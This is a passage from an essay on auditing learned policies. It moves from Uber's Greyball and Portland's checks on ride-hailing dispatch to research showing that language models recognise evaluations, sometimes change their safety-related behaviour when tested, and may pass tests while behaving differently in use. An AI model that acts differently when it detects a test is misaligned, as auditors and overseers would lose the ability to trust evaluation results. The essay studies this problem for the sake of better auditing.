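Greyball shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on accounts that a company can recognize, although it isn't evidence that learned policies evade tests, because people wrote its rule. If those officers had been comparing neighborhoods, the refusals would have looked like terrible service in every neighborhood they tested. A company could also send its best drivers to known testers, which would hide a real gap.

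The Portland Bureau of Transportation was able to check whether Uber or Lyft was sending better drivers to inspectors. In most of the city, inspectors ordered cars through the app, but at the airport they could walk up to drivers waiting in a parking lot. If either company had been sending better drivers, those who came through the app should have passed more often, but the results were not markedly different. The bureau also searched customer complaints for areas where people regularly couldn't get a ride, especially underserved neighborhoods, and found no sign that either company had blocked customers because of their location.

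The bureau admitted that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative," and the evidence on neighborhoods was weaker than the evidence on inspections. Walk-up checks test the quality of drivers, not whether cars come to a neighborhood at all. People who have given up on a service may not complain about it. A stronger check would use the company's logs to compare test requests with ordinary customers' requests from the same streets at the same hour.

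A dispatch policy might also treat testers differently without anyone intending it. Lyft's formula gives a lower score to matches that are likely to be canceled. If the company predicts cancellations partly from a rider's history, an account that requests many cars and cancels most of them could start getting worse service. Auditors can limit this by taking the rides they order and spreading requests over many accounts.

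Language models may recognize a test from its content. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found that each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognized a test. An auditor who reads only a model's responses could therefore miss this recognition. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides a way to measure how well leading models distinguish tests from ordinary conversations.

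It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes experiments in which making a model more or less aware of a test changed its safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites a study that found at most small effects in open reasoning models. OpenAI says test awareness has already influenced some results. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

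*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument." The published dispatch policies seem much less exposed to it because their inputs are places, times and fares, and because an auditor can use records of ordinary trips that were never part of a test.

### Whether measuring harm is enough

A skeptic could say that auditors don't need to discuss a policy's objective. People in B need cars, and a regulator can measure whether they get them. Washington's case against Amazon ended in refunds and penalties without establishing why the company had excluded two ZIP codes. A city could require companies to fill 85% of requests in every district and let them decide how. Looking for hidden goals can also lead to mistakes, as it did for the auditor that kept wrongly reporting a desire for user engagement.

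For harm that has already happened, this is largely right. A resident who waited 40 minutes shouldn't have to prove what a value function was doing. But past waits don't show what the policy will do when conditions change. Suppose a hospital opens in B, and drivers who go there can now earn as much afterward as they would in A. If the old gap arose because the value function correctly estimated low earnings in B, it should shrink as the function updates. If the policy had learned to send drivers downtown regardless of earnings, the gap could remain. The waits recorded before the hospital opened might be the same in both cases.

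Tests have the same limitation. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, passing an evaluation shows only that a model is one of a group of policies that all look the same on that test. Some of those policies may behave differently in use.

Attributing an objective to a learned policy is useful if it helps predict what the policy does in new conditions. If it doesn't, the auditor should drop it. An auditor can use the scores that predicted the choices of Brown and Young's agents without believing that the agents wanted anything.

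How much it matters to know a learned policy's objective depends on the system. A city that receives weekly waiting times for every neighborhood can notice a new gap and order a fix quickly, so it may rarely need to know the objective. Measuring harm afterward is a much poorer safeguard when the first failure could be severe or irreversible.
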